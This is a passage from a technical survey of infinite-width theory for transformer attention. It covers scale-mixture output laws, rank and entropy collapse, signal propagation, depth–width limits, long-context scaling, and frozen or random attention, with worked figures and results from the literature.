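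The proof next fixes the scores at arbitrary numbers. The attention weights are then constants, the layer is a linear combination of value vectors, and Yang's theorem applies directly. This gives the right limit for each setting of the scores. But the actual scores depend on the same weights as the other vectors in the network, so the convergence has to be uniform over a bounded range that contains the scores with probability close to one. The convergence is uniform because ψ changes little when the scores change little. Finally, the proof replaces the finite network's scores with their Gaussian limits. The error this introduces goes to zero because the conditional expectation is a continuous function of the scores.

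The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The vectors that enter the attention layer are bounded functions of Gaussian vectors, which rules out ReLU outputs. Sakai and colleagues keep this condition to simplify the proof and consider it inessential.
- W_Q and W_K are different matrices, and the network uses them only to compute queries and keys. This excludes tied weights, W_Q = W_K, with which a token's score for itself would grow like √n.
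- Every matrix is n × n, so queries and keys are as long as the token vectors. In practice they are shorter by a factor of H.
- The number of tokens and the number of heads stay fixed as n grows.
- There is one attention layer, and its weights are random.

### How far the output is from a Gaussian

Take one head and values that are uncorrelated with variance one. Given the attention weights aⱼ of a token, its output has variance

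V = Σⱼ aⱼ²,

which lies between 1/s, when all s tokens get equal weight, and 1, when one token gets everything. The output is Y = √V · N, where N is a standard Gaussian independent of V. Hence E[Y²] = E[V] and E[Y⁴] = 3E[V²].

The usual measure of departure from a Gaussian is the excess kurtosis, E[Y⁴]/E[Y²]² − 3, which is zero for a Gaussian. Here it equals

3 Var(V)/E[V]².

With H heads, the average of H independent copies of V replaces V. This average has the same mean as V and 1/H of its variance, so the excess kurtosis falls as 1/H, but widening the layer does not reduce it.

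For two tokens with independent scores of variance one, V has mean 0.637, as before, and variance 0.0162, so the excess kurtosis is 3 × 0.0162/0.637² = 0.12. The same calculation for four tokens gives about twice as much:

| Tokens | E[V] | Var(V) | Excess kurtosis, H = 1 | H = 2 | H = 16 | H = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.637 | 0.0162 | 0.120 | 0.060 | 0.0075 | 0.0005 |
| 4 | 0.392 | 0.0125 | 0.243 | 0.122 | 0.015 | 0.001 |

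These departures are small, and the excess kurtosis doesn't keep growing with the number of tokens s. V is a ratio of sums over tokens, and those sums fluctuate less, relative to their size, when there are many tokens. For very large s, the excess kurtosis of a single head is roughly 105/s, or about 0.05 for 2,048 tokens. It is also zero if all the tokens are identical, since the weighted average of identical values is the same for any weights.

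The output has more extreme values than a Gaussian of the same variance, and only in this weak sense is the limit heavy-tailed, as Sakai and colleagues call it. Because V cannot exceed 1, the probability that |Y| exceeds a given threshold is never larger than for a Gaussian with variance one. *Scale Mixtures of Neural Network Gaussian Processes* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2021) constructs mixtures with much heavier tails by drawing the variance of a network's readout weights from an inverse-gamma distribution, which has no upper bound. This produces Student's t processes, whose tails fall only as a power of the threshold.

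### The dependence between coordinates

A histogram of single outputs cannot show the dependence between coordinates, which comes from their shared attention weights. Two coordinates of a token's output are Y₁ = √V · N₁ and Y₂ = √V · N₂, with N₁ and N₂ independent, and their squares have covariance

Cov(Y₁², Y₂²) = E[V²] − E[V]² = Var(V),

and this does not shrink with width. In the example with two tokens it is 0.0162. For a single pair of coordinates the effect is slight, since the correlation between the two squares is only 0.019. It becomes important when many coordinates act together. If the n coordinates were independent Gaussians, the standard deviation of their mean square would be √(2/n) of its average, which is 4.5% for n = 1,000 and 0.45% for n = 100,000. In the attention layer with one head it is about 20% at both widths.

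A finite MLP is also a scale mixture, but its random variance converges to a constant as the width grows. Suppose a ReLU network has one hidden layer of width n, σ² = 2 and pre-activations of variance one. Conditional on the hidden units, its outputs are Gaussian with variance V = (2/n) Σⱼ φ(zⱼ)². V has mean 1 and variance 5/n, so the covariance of two squared outputs is 5/n and the excess kurtosis is 15/n. At n = 125 the excess kurtosis is 0.12, the same as for the wide attention head with two tokens. At n = 1,000 the network's excess kurtosis is only 0.015, while the wide attention head's is still 0.12.

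Hanin (2022), in *Random Fully Connected Neural Networks as Perturbatively Solvable Hierarchies*, proved the general version for MLPs using cumulants. These are numbers that describe a distribution, and for a Gaussian all those above second order are zero. For two uncorrelated outputs with mean zero, the covariance of their squares is a fourth-order cumulant. Hanin showed that in an MLP of fixed depth all fourth-order cumulants are at most of order 1/n, and that in deep networks the dependence between units grows with the ratio of depth to width. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021), his book with Daniel Roberts and Sho Yaida, describes this dependence as an interaction between neurons that disappears at infinite width. In standard attention, the dependence remains even at infinite width.

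### What the simulations can detect

Sakai and colleagues compared their limit with finite layers on sequences of four tokens, drawing 50,000 samples for each distribution. The tokens were uncorrelated and had unit variance, so the second row of the table applies. They clipped the coordinates at ±100 to satisfy the assumption of bounded inputs, a value that a standard Gaussian practically never reaches.

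The first experiment simulated a two-head layer at widths n of 16, 64, 256 and 1,024. The divergence between the simulated output and the predicted limit, averaged over ten trials at each width, fell steadily as n grew. In a second experiment, with n fixed at 256, the scores with 1/√n scaling stayed spread out as predicted, while those with 1/n scaling clustered tightly around zero. The output histograms also matched the limit law, with both 1 and 256 heads.

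The match for 256 heads is weak evidence for the mixture law. The excess kurtosis estimated from 50,000 samples has a standard error of about √(24/50,000) = 0.022. For one head, the predicted excess kurtosis is 0.243, eleven times the standard error, so an experiment of this size can easily distinguish the mixture from a Gaussian. For 256 heads, the predicted value is only 0.001, well below the standard error, so a Gaussian with the right variance would have fitted that histogram equally well.

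In their last experiment, Sakai and colleagues used the layout of real transformers, where each head works with vectors of length d = n/H. They kept d at 64 and simulated widths of 64, 256 and 1,024 with 1, 4 and 16 heads. The output again closely followed the limit law, although the theorem does not cover this case. One reason for the close match is that a score built from d products has an excess kurtosis of 6/d, which is only 0.09 for d = 64, so the scores are nearly Gaussian. But their remaining deviation from a Gaussian does not shrink as n grows with d held at 64.

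All these comparisons test the body of the distribution, not its tails. Among 50,000 samples, only about five exceed a threshold that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being exceeded per draw. For a threshold with a one in a million chance, the probability that any sample exceeds it is about 5%. The simulations therefore do not show whether the limit law predicts rare outputs correctly at finite width.

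### Several layers, many tokens and training

The proof doesn't carry over directly to a stack of attention layers, because it requires the inner products of the incoming tokens, xⱼ · xₖ/n, to converge to constants. The outputs of an attention layer violate this condition because their inner products depend on the random scores. A second attention layer would therefore receive a random kernel, and its scores would be Gaussian only conditional on the first layer's scores. The result would presumably be a chain of mixtures, with each layer adding a level of randomness. Sakai and colleagues identify the extension to several layers as an open difficulty, and nobody appears to have published it as of December 2026. Even for one layer, Agazzi and colleagues left 1/√d scaling out of their error bounds, because it requires a central limit theorem for the scores with an explicit convergence rate.

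The closest result for deep networks, *Homogenized Transformers* (Koubbi, Geshkovski and Rigollet, 2026), takes a different limit. It keeps the token dimension fixed and stacks many random attention layers, each of which moves the tokens by a small step. As the number of layers grows and the steps shrink, the tokens' path through the network converges to the solution of a stochastic differential equation. The equation's Gaussian noise comes from adding up many layers, so the argument works even with a single head per layer. But the result doesn't give a law for a wide transformer with a moderate number of layers.

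Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *Gaussian Equivalence for Multi-Head Self-Attention*, analyse one random layer with a fixed number of heads, in which the number of tokens grows in proportion to the width. For orthogonal tokens, they subtract the contribution of uniform attention from the output and prove that the singular values of the remainder have the same limiting distribution as in a simpler model. That model replaces the attention weights with the scores plus independent Gaussian noise. If the scores have variance one, the scores account for 58% of the variance of these replacement weights and the noise for the rest. This Gaussian equivalence is compatible with the mixture law because it concerns the singular values of the whole output matrix, not the distribution of a single output.

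Training raises a further problem, because the assumptions allow the network to use W_Q and W_K only to compute queries and keys, but backpropagation also uses their transposes. Existing theories of learning in attention avoid this problem or take other limits. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) uses the same two-level structure, with Gaussian scores and an output that is Gaussian given the scores, as the prior in a Bayesian account of how a head learns to copy tokens. Conditioning on data therefore replaces gradient descent. *Infinite Limits of Multi-head Transformer Dynamics* (2024) follows training but takes the number of heads to infinity.

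## How signals travel through many attention layers

The limit laws for attention mostly describe a single layer. GPT-3 has 96 layers, and an effect that is harmless in one layer can become severe when every layer repeats it. Signal propagation is the study of how such effects accumulate. It tracks two quantities through the layers of a random network: the lengths of the token vectors and the angles between them. If the lengths explode or all the angles shrink to zero, the last layers receive almost no information about the input, so training has little information to start from.

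Both quantities follow from the kernel. The squared length of token i is n K(xᵢ, xᵢ), and the cosine of the angle between two tokens is their correlation, written ρ.

### Order and chaos in MLPs

The theory for MLPs dates from *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (Poole et al., 2016). When two inputs are almost parallel and their lengths have settled, each layer multiplies the gap 1 − ρ, where ρ is their correlation, by χ = σ² E[φ̇(u)²]. Nearby inputs converge if χ is below one (the ordered phase) and separate if it is above one (the chaotic phase). The logarithm of χ is related to the Lyapunov exponent, which measures how fast small differences grow in a dynamical system. A ReLU network with σ² = 2 has χ = 1 exactly, so its correlations approach one slowly.

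### Rank collapse

Attention pulls tokens together because each output is a weighted average of the same values. Suppose there are two tokens and no skip connection. Let a be the weight that token 1 puts on value v₁, and b the weight that token 2 puts on it. The two outputs then differ by

(a − b)(v₁ − v₂),

and since a and b both lie between 0 and 1, this is always shorter than v₁ − v₂.

The factor a − b itself shrinks as the tokens become similar. Similar tokens have similar queries, so they distribute their attention in nearly the same way. Their keys are also similar, so both weights are close to one half. For nearly equal tokens,

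a − b ≈ ¼ (q₁ − q₂) · (k₁ − k₂)/√d,

which is a product of two small differences. Multiplying by v₁ − v₂ brings in a third. Tokens that differ by a small amount δ therefore leave the layer with a difference proportional to δ³.

Repeated cubing shrinks the gap 1 − ρ between two tokens extremely fast. In the limit with many heads and standard random scores, with the tokens rescaled to equal length after each layer, two orthogonal tokens have a gap of 0.215 after one layer and 0.0023 after two. Each later layer reduces the gap to roughly a quarter of its cube, which gives 3 × 10⁻⁹ after three layers and 7 × 10⁻²⁷ after four, when the two vectors are identical in 32-bit arithmetic. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas proved in 2021 that attention without skip connections collapses in this way, doubly exponentially in depth. This is called rank collapse because the matrix whose rows are the tokens has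 rank one when all its rows point in the same direction.

A skip connection slows this down, because it carries the difference between the tokens past the attention layer. Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2022), in *Signal Propagation in Transformers*, worked out by how much. They add α times the attention output to each token and assume that attention is uniform, so that both tokens receive the same added vector. This leaves x₁ − x₂ unchanged but multiplies the squared length of x₁ + x₂ by 1 + α² on average. For two tokens of equal length the result is

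1 − ρ′ = (1 − ρ)/(1 + α²(1 + ρ)/2),

where ρ′ is the cosine after the layer. If the tokens start out orthogonal, the gap after ℓ layers is 2/((1 + α²)^ℓ + 1).

| Layers | Gap 1 − ρ, no skip | Skip, α = 1 | Skip, α = 1/√24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.215 | 0.667 | 0.980 |
| 2 | 0.0023 | 0.400 | 0.959 |
| 3 | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.222 | 0.939 |
| 4 | 7 × 10⁻²⁷ | 0.118 | 0.919 |
| 24 | practically 0 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.546 |

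Dong et al. found that skip connections prevent rank collapse. That is true at any finite depth, but with α = 1 the gap between the tokens' cosine and 1 roughly halves at every layer, so almost none of it remains after 24 layers. Making α smaller in deeper networks helps. With α = 1/√L, the factor (1 + 1/L)^L never exceeds e, so the cosine between two initially orthogonal tokens stays below (e − 1)/(e + 1) ≈ 0.46 at any depth.

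Assuming uniform attention makes little difference in this example. With α = 1, random scores of variance one would change the gap after the first layer from 0.667 to 0.695. Noci and colleagues also replaced the MLP nonlinearity with a linear function, which is the more favourable case because ReLU layers bring tokens closer together and speed up the collapse. Results for layer normalisation are mixed. In Noci and colleagues' simulations, placing it before the attention layer, as most deep transformers do, slowed the alignment. This is probably because the token vectors keep growing along the skip connections while the normalised attention output does not, so each further layer changes them relatively less.

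### What collapse does to the gradients

When all tokens are identical, the attention weights don't affect the output, so changing W_Q or W_K has no effect either. Noci and colleagues prove that the gradients for both matrices are exactly zero in this case, which means the network can no longer learn where to attend.

Near collapse, the gradients are small but not zero. For s Gaussian tokens with pairwise correlation ρ, the squared gradient of the attention output is proportional to (1 − ρ)² for the query matrix and to 1 + (s − 1)ρ for the value matrix. In the two-token example with α = 1, four layers therefore reduce the squared query gradient to 1.4% of its original size and nearly double the squared value gradient.

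Noci and colleagues suggest that this imbalance partly explains why transformers usually need Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each parameter separately, instead of plain stochastic gradient descent, which uses one step size for all parameters. They tested the idea on German-to-English translation, using a transformer with six encoder and six decoder layers. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure overlap with reference translations, averaged over five runs.

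| Training method | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent, standard layer normalisation | 31.36 |
| Gradient descent, no normalisation, α = 1/√L | 32.79 |
| The same, with rescaled attention scores | 35.69 |
| Adam, normalisation after each block | 35.39 |
| Adam, normalisation before each block | 35.10 |

The scores are rescaled so that the predicted gradients of queries and values match at initialisation. This rescaling accounts for most of the improvement and closes the gap to Adam. The result is good evidence that the theory identifies a real obstacle, but it comes from one small translation task.

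### Predicting trainability at initialisation

The MLP layers of a transformer can push tokens apart, which opens the possibility of balancing them against attention. Cowsik, Nebabu and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Dynamics of Signal Propagation Predict Trainability of Transformers*, derived equations for both. They assume that all s tokens have the same length and that every pair has the same cosine ρ, so two numbers describe the whole sequence. For tokens with squared length n and scores with variance c, the squared length of an attention output and the inner product of two outputs, both divided by n, have the same form,

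(1 + (s − 1)ρw)/(1 + (s − 1)w),

with w = exp(−c(1 − ρ)) for the squared length and w = exp(−cρ(1 − ρ)) for the inner product.

The formula is approximate because it ignores fluctuations in the softmax denominator. For two orthogonal tokens and c = 1, it gives a squared length of 0.731, while the exact value is 0.637. The approximation improves with many tokens and also near collapse, where the two expressions differ only by a term of order (1 − ρ)³, as in the cubic law.

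A skip connection can multiply the old token by √(1 − α²) and the attention output by α. Near collapse, attention contributes almost nothing to the gap between tokens, so each attention layer multiplies that gap by 1 − α² if the token lengths stay fixed. With α² = 1/8, 12% of the gap remains after 16 attention layers. To keep the gap from shrinking, each MLP layer has to widen it by 14%.

Cowsik and colleagues used tanh as the nonlinearity, so larger weights make the network more chaotic. With α² = 1/8 in both kinds of block, the tokens collapse onto a line if the MLP weights have a standard deviation below about 2/√n. Above that value, in the chaotic phase, they spread out until every pair is separated by the same nonzero angle. This avoids rank collapse but still destroys information, because the final angle doesn't depend on how the two tokens were related in the input.

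The theory uses two exponents. One is the growth rate of the angle between tokens near collapse, and the other is the rate at which gradients grow or shrink as they pass backward through the layers. The two exponents change sign together in a plain MLP but can do so separately in a transformer, so all four combinations are possible, including tokens collapsing while gradients explode. Cowsik and colleagues conclude that a good initialisation has both exponents at zero.

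The equations matched the average lengths and angles and the location of the phase boundaries in simulations of random transformers with 16 layers, 256 tokens and width 64. The largest discrepancy was in the gradient exponent at strong attention, where the measurements also fluctuated most. The simulations also supported the assumption of equal cosines, since tokens that started in two groups, with cosines of 0.75 within a group and 0.5 between groups, lost this grouping as depth increased.

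They then trained such networks and found that the two exponents, computed before training, predict the final test loss well, and that the loss is lowest where both exponents are zero. They describe this condition as necessary and sufficient, but the support for it is experimental, from single-head transformers that differ in their initialisation, and not a theorem. The exponents can be used to predict which of several initial settings will train well, but not what the trained network computes.

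In *Transformers Get Stable*, Kedia and colleagues (2024) used formulas for the size of signals and gradients to choose an initialisation that keeps both constant through the network. They used it to train transformers with 1,000 layers.

*Two Failure Modes of Deep Transformers and How to Avoid Them* (Giorlandino and Goldt, 2025) describes entropy collapse, a different problem that strong attention scores can cause. Each token puts nearly all its attention on very few others, which preserves differences between tokens but makes training unstable. The paper treats the softmax like the Random Energy Model, a statistical physics model of a system with many states whose energies are random. It derives diagrams that show which initial settings avoid both kinds of collapse.

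If a token's s scores are independent Gaussians with standard deviation g, entropy collapse begins at g = √(2 log s). The sum of the scores' exponentials comes mainly from scores near g², and roughly s · exp(−g²/2) tokens score that high. Below the threshold there are many such tokens and attention is spread out, while above it there are typically none and the few highest scores dominate. The threshold is 3.9 for 2,048 tokens and 5.3 for a million. A standard initialisation has g = 1, so it is well below the threshold and is exposed to rank collapse instead.

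None of these theories describes how the signal travels after training has changed the weights. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) measured how strongly each layer stretches small perturbations in Pythia, a family of open language models with published training checkpoints. The average over layers settled early in training, but the values for individual layers kept changing. A single exponent for all layers, which is natural for a random network, therefore describes a trained one only roughly.

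### When depth and width grow together

The recursions above follow averages and become exact at infinite width. A finite network deviates from them, and the deviations accumulate over the layers. In a random ReLU MLP with σ² = 2, each layer multiplies the squared length of its input by an independent random factor with mean 1 and variance 5/n. After L layers, the logarithm of the squared length is therefore roughly Gaussian, with variance 5L/n and mean −5L/(2n).

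Depth L and width n enter only through the ratio L/n. At n = 1,000, the standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.22 for 10 layers and 0.71 for 100 layers. A 100-layer network must be ten times as wide as a 10-layer network to be equally close to its infinite-width limit.

The same example shows why the order of the two limits matters. If n goes to infinity first, the squared length stays at its initial value at every depth. If L goes to infinity first, with n fixed, the mean of its logarithm falls without bound, and the output of practically every network shrinks to zero. The average squared length over networks still doesn't change, because a shrinking fraction of networks has increasingly large outputs. Theorems that take n to infinity at fixed depth don't capture this behavior.

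Letting L and n grow together with L/n fixed keeps the randomness. Hanin and Nica first analysed this joint limit for MLPs, and Noci, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Shaped Transformer*, extended it to a modified form of attention. They need each layer to change the kernel only slightly, by an average amount of order 1/n and a random amount of order 1/√n. Over a number of layers proportional to n, such steps add up to the solution of a stochastic differential equation

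dK = b(K) dt + Σ(K)^½ dB,

where t is the layer number divided by n, b is the drift, B is Brownian motion and Σ sets the size of the noise.

Standard attention does not fit this scheme. Even with very small scores, the softmax averages over all tokens, and that changes the kernel by a finite amount in every layer. Noci and colleagues therefore subtract the uniform average, add the identity matrix so that each token mainly attends to itself, and divide the scores by a further factor proportional to √n:

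A = I + softmax(scores/(τ√n)) − (1/s) 𝟏𝟏ᵀ,

where τ is a constant and 𝟏𝟏ᵀ is the matrix of ones. They call the result shaped attention. In their simulations, omitting any of the three changes made the kernel degenerate at large depth.

The output is a scale mixture, as in a single layer of standard attention, but here the variance is random because noise accumulates over many layers.

The equation describes finite networks well. In 4,096 random shaped transformers with width 200 and 150 layers, the distribution of the cosine between two tokens closely followed the prediction. This was a demanding test because L/n was 0.75, compared with 96/12,288, or 0.008, for GPT-3. The kernel could still blow up at finite depth, since the drift is cubic in K, but Noci and colleagues only produced this with unrealistically long input vectors. In preliminary experiments, the shaped transformer trained without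 layer normalisation about as fast as well-tuned standard transformers.

The result is mostly negative for standard transformers. It describes an architecture modified to have a joint limit in depth and width, and the reasons for the modifications are also reasons why the standard architecture has no such limit. A smaller change is to scale each layer's contribution by 1/√L, the same scaling used against rank collapse. Each layer then adds noise with variance proportional to 1/(Ln), so the total variance added by L layers is proportional to only 1/n. Hayou and Yang proved that, for residual networks with this scaling, depth and width can go to infinity in either order, or together, with the same deterministic result. How learning rates should change with depth during training is a separate problem.

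### Long contexts

Most width limits also hold the number of tokens s fixed. If s grows while the scores keep the same size, even a key that scores clearly higher than the rest receives a weight of only about 1/s. Keeping attention selective requires multiplying the scores by a factor β that grows with s.

How fast β must grow with s depends on how the keys' scores are distributed. If one key leads all the others by a fixed margin, β has to grow like log s for that key's exponential to match the sum of the others. If the scores are independent Gaussians, the threshold computed above grows like √(log s). *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (Bruno, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a third case, in which the query is fixed and the keys are random points on a sphere in d dimensions. In that case, the critical β is of order s^(2/(d − 1)).

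Their argument is based on the number of keys near the query. A key at distance r from the query gets exp(−βr²/2) times the weight of a perfect match, so only keys within a distance of about 1/√β matter. The surface of a sphere in d dimensions is (d − 1)-dimensional, so the expected number of keys within that distance is proportional to s · β^(−(d − 1)/2). The critical β keeps this number constant as s grows. If β grows faster, all the attention goes to the nearest key, and if it grows more slowly, attention spreads over more and more keys.

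At the critical scale, a few keys share most of the weight, and their shares remain random however long the context is. Below that scale, the output is an average over the neighbourhood of the query, shifted slightly towards the region where the keys are densest. With a skip connection and an identity value matrix, this shift moves tokens from sparse regions into dense ones, a milder form of the clustering that causes rank collapse.

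The formula should not be applied directly to a head with d = 128, because it relies on some keys lying very close to the query. Among a million random directions in 128 dimensions, the closest to the query has a cosine of only about 0.4 with it, so the Gaussian threshold is the better guide. The formula's exponent at d = 128 is 2/127, so a context 1,000 times longer would raise the critical β by only 11%. The result becomes relevant if real keys lie near a surface of much lower dimension, since Bruno and colleagues show that this lower dimension can then replace d. With an effective d of 11, the same increase in context would quadruple the critical β.

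Language models also let each token attend only to earlier ones, which makes position matter. In one test, GPT-3.5 had to answer a question from 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer. Accuracy was highest when that document came first, fairly high when it came last, and about 20 percentage points lower than the highest when it was in the middle. This effect is called "lost in the middle".

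*Kinetic Theory for Transformers and the Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomenon* (Duerinckx, Geshkovski and Rossi, 2026) derives such a curve from a simple model with no trained matrices. Each token is a point on a circle, and each layer moves it a little towards the tokens before it, with more weight on recent ones. As s goes to infinity, the points follow a deterministic flow, and the last token does not depend on any single earlier one. The dependence on position appears only in the next term, of order 1/s, which measures the correlation between the last token and each starting point.

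The equation for this term has an exact solution when tokens are independent and uniformly distributed. If the network is not too deep and attention favors recent tokens, the correlation has a single minimum at an intermediate position. It is higher for early tokens because every later token attends to them, directly and through other tokens, and higher for late tokens because of the recency weighting.

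The model reproduces the shape of the measured curve but not its size. Its retrieval accuracy is a position-independent constant plus a correction of order 1/s. With a vocabulary of eight tokens and a context of 4,000, the correction changes accuracy by well under a tenth of a percentage point over most positions, compared with about 20 points in GPT-3.5. So causal attention with a recency bias can produce a U-shaped preference in a random model, but trained models must amplify it greatly, or other causes must contribute to their neglect of the middle.

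## What attention can learn with fixed features

The limits so far mostly describe transformers before training. The simplest way to extend them is to assume that the network's features stay fixed and that training only adjusts their coefficients. The features are the outputs of frozen units in random-feature models and the gradients at the start of training in the kernel regime. In both cases, the trained model is linear in these features, and the kernel determines which functions it learns from few examples.

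Fixed features limit an attention layer more than they limit an MLP. Each head's random initial weights continue to determine where it attends, and training changes only how the heads are combined.

### A layer of random heads

Fu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *What Can a Single Attention Layer Learn?*, worked out which functions such a layer can learn and how many examples it needs. Their layer receives one query token x₀ and s key tokens, each a vector of length one with d entries, and computes a single number:

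f = Σₕ (1/s) Σᵢ φ(x₀ᵀ Wₕ xᵢ) (vₕ · xᵢ).

Here h indexes the H heads, φ is the ReLU that replaces softmax, and Wₕ combines the query and key matrices of head h into one matrix. The entries of Wₕ are independent Gaussians and stay frozen. Training adjusts only the value vectors vₕ, and f is linear in them.

Every term of the inner sum involves the query and a single key, so f is always an average of the form (1/s) Σᵢ F(x₀, xᵢ). The layer can estimate how many keys resemble the query, but it can't detect that two keys resemble each other, and it ignores the order of the keys. Fu and colleagues proved that, with enough heads, the layer can approximate any such average if F has a power series whose coefficients shrink fast enough.

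They measure the difficulty of a target function by a number B, a weighted sum of the squared coefficients of that series, in which the weight grows roughly like 4ᵏ with the degree k. After training on P examples, the layer's expected loss exceeds that of the best function in the class by at most about

√B (√(1/P) + √(d²/H)),

up to logarithmic factors and a factor for the confidence level. The number of examples needed is therefore proportional to B, and for the targets they consider B doesn't depend on the number of tokens.

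For the target (1/s) Σᵢ (x₀ · xᵢ)ᵖ, the upper bounds on the number of examples needed are about (4d)ᵖ for attention and ((s + 2)d)ᵖ for a random-feature MLP that receives all the tokens as one long vector, ignoring factors polynomial in p. With d = s = 16 and p = 3, that is 262,000 examples for attention and 24 million for the MLP. The MLP has to learn separately for each position the function that the attention layer applies to all positions by design. Because both figures are upper bounds, their ratio compares what the theory guarantees, not necessarily what the models need.

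In simulations with d = s = 16, the attention layer did much better than the MLP at learning averages of (β · xᵢ)² and (β · xᵢ)⁴, where β is a fixed direction. The MLP learned almost nothing. The attention layer had 1,000 heads, the MLP had 17,000 units to match the number of trained parameters, and the training sets ranged from 16 to 4,096 examples. The bound is pessimistic here because, with 4,096 examples, it takes about a million heads to make its second term as small as its first.

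The choice of random distribution also matters. Fu and colleagues observed that weight matrices in BERT, a trained language model, often look more like the identity matrix than like noise with mean zero. When they added a multiple of the identity to every Wₕ, so that heads gave more weight to keys similar to the query, the layer became better at learning the average of (x₀ · xᵢ)³(β · xᵢ) but worse at learning the two targets that don't involve the query. Better random features can thus replace some of what training would achieve, but choosing them requires knowing what kind of function to expect.

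### Freezing queries and keys in a whole transformer

A single layer of this kind cannot continue a pattern from earlier in a text, which language models routinely do with induction heads. An induction head is an attention head that attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, so after "A B … A" it raises the probability of B. The usual mechanism takes two layers. In the first, a head attends from each token to the one before it, so the vector for B carries the information that A came before. In the second, a head at the last A attends to a token whose predecessor was A, such as B.

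Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, tested whether a transformer needs trained queries and keys for this. They compared a standard transformer of the Llama type with three variants:

- Frozen-QK keeps W_Q and W_K at their random initial values and trains everything else, including values, MLP layers and embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input).
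- Frozen-MLP keeps the MLP layers at their initial values and trains the rest.
- MixiT replaces the attention weights with a fixed random matrix that is the same for every input. The matrix follows the recipe for shaped attention, which prevents rank collapse.

In the retrieval task, the model receives up to 30 pairs of symbols followed by the first symbol of one pair, and has to produce the second. The k-hop task chains several such lookups. The other tasks include adding ten-digit numbers, checking whether parentheses balance, classifying Yelp reviews as positive or negative, and predicting the next token in ordinary text.

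| Task | Standard | Frozen-MLP | Frozen-QK | MixiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, accuracy | 100% | 100% | 97.01% | 11.24% |
| k-hop lookup, accuracy | 99.99% | 99.89% | 96.73% | 48.58% |
| Addition, accuracy | 98.58% | – | 100% | 100% |
| Parentheses, accuracy | 95.80% | – | 97.38% | 96.17% |
| Yelp reviews, accuracy | 90.55% | – | 90.86% | 92.56% |
| Wikitext-103, log perplexity (lower is better) | 2.78 | – | 3.07 | 3.73 |
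| Fineweb-edu, log perplexity (lower is better) | 3.05 | – | 3.16 | 4.08 |

Frozen-QK nearly matches the standard model on retrieval, and its attention patterns show the two-layer mechanism just described. Its perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, is 12% higher than the standard model's on educational web text (Fineweb-edu) and 34% higher on Wikipedia articles (Wikitext-103). MixiT mostly fails at retrieval, and its perplexity is 2.6 to 2.8 times the standard model's. Attention that ignores content is good enough for addition, parentheses and sentiment, where the MLP layers can work with any fixed mixture of the tokens, but not for tasks where the input determines where the relevant token is.

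Frozen-QK fixes W_Q and W_K, but its attention patterns can still change during training, so its success should not be credited to fixed features. An attention score also depends on the token vectors. The embeddings and lower layers keep training, so they can learn to produce vectors to which the random matrices give useful scores. Dong and colleagues also proved that one layer of attention with frozen queries and keys, followed by an MLP, can approximate any continuous function whose outputs each depend only on earlier tokens, provided the inputs are bounded. The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but it does not give the number of training examples needed or guarantee that training finds those weights.

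An earlier design by Zhong and Andreas comes closer to a random-feature model. It trains only the embeddings and the output layer and freezes the rest. In Dong and colleagues' tests, it learned addition perfectly with two layers, but its accuracy fell to 24% with eight and 23% with 16. MixiT scored 100% at all three depths. In language models built on the frozen design, the covariance between the final vectors of different tokens rose from 0.002 with two layers to 0.054 with 32, while for MixiT it stayed between 0.0009 and 0.0026 at every depth. This looks like rank collapse, and it means that adding layers, which helps trained transformers, can make frozen ones much worse.

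Memorising arbitrary facts depends more on the MLP layers than on learned attention, though both contribute. On about 262,000 random associations, the standard model stored 2.98 bits per trained parameter, Frozen-QK 2.25, MixiT 2.18 and Frozen-MLP 1.13.

### Which algorithms an infinitely wide transformer can learn

A model that has learned a procedure should be able to apply it to longer sequences, so high accuracy on short ones isn't enough to show that it has learned one. Davidovich and Ringel's *Algorithmic Task Capture, Computational Complexity, and Inductive Bias of Infinite Transformers* uses this idea to define task capture. A transformer captures a task if, after training on a fixed number of examples up to some size s₀, it needs only about log(s/s₀) more examples to solve the task at any larger size s. It may fail on a small fraction δ of inputs, and this condition must hold for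 every sufficiently small δ.

They then derive a limit on what an infinitely wide transformer can capture, by treating the trained model itself as an algorithm. In the kernel regime its prediction for an input X is

f(X) = Σᵥ αᵥ K(X, Xᵥ),

a weighted sum over the P training inputs Xᵥ. Anyone can compute this sum without building an infinite network. Sampling random score matrices estimates the kernel, and each sample takes about s³ operations. The sampling error is proportional to √(P/N) for N samples, so N has to grow in proportion to P. Since P grows only like log s, the whole computation takes about s³(log s)² operations. A task that needs more than s^(3+ε) operations, for some ε > 0, is therefore out of reach. If the transformer had captured it, this calculation would solve it too quickly.

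Replacing the infinite network with a finite one gives a better bound. One forward pass takes about s² operations because attention compares every token with every other. If a width that grows like a power of log s is enough to approximate the infinite network, the bound drops to s^(2+ε). Davidovich and Ringel obtain this bound for both the lazy regime and what they call the rich regime, in which the features change during training. So feature learning might greatly reduce the number of examples a transformer needs without letting it capture more complex algorithms.

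The conclusion about the rich regime assumes that the gap between finite and infinite networks shrinks in proportion to 1/width, with a factor that grows only as a power of P. The paper proves a version of this for the average prediction of a network trained with added noise in the standard scaling, but not for the rich regime. An ordinary transformer of fixed size already uses about s² operations on a forward pass, so the bound adds only that unlimited width doesn't raise this ceiling. The bound doesn't cover models that write out intermediate steps, because they run many forward passes.

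In Davidovich and Ringel's experiments, transformers learned induction and sorting. They also learned to search for a three-token string on average, though individual runs varied. They failed to parse a context-free grammar, which the paper's bound rules out, and to find shortest paths and minimum cuts in graphs, which it permits. Networks with 40 layers also failed on the graph tasks, so the cause is probably not a lack of depth. Davidovich and Ringel conjecture that the kernel strongly favours functions much simpler than the most complex ones the bound allows. If so, a function can satisfy the bound and still be hard for these networks to learn.

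### The width needed for the kernel regime

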